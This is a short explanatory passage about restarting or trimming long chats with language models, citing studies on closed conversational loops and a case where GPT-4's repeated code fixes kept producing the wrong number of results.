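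Removing text also does little to increase variety when the model has no other information to use. In the closed loops that Kong and colleagues studied, removing long-term memory didn't make the conversations more varied. A chat is different if the user's messages keep adding information, and those messages remain in the summaries.

Restarting can also carry the original problem into the new chat. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues examined, a user had asked GPT-4 for a program that should always produce ten results. Successive corrected versions produced two, then eight, then two again, because each correction adjusted the same faulty lines. The user finally asked for a text, including the code, that would let a new chat continue from there.
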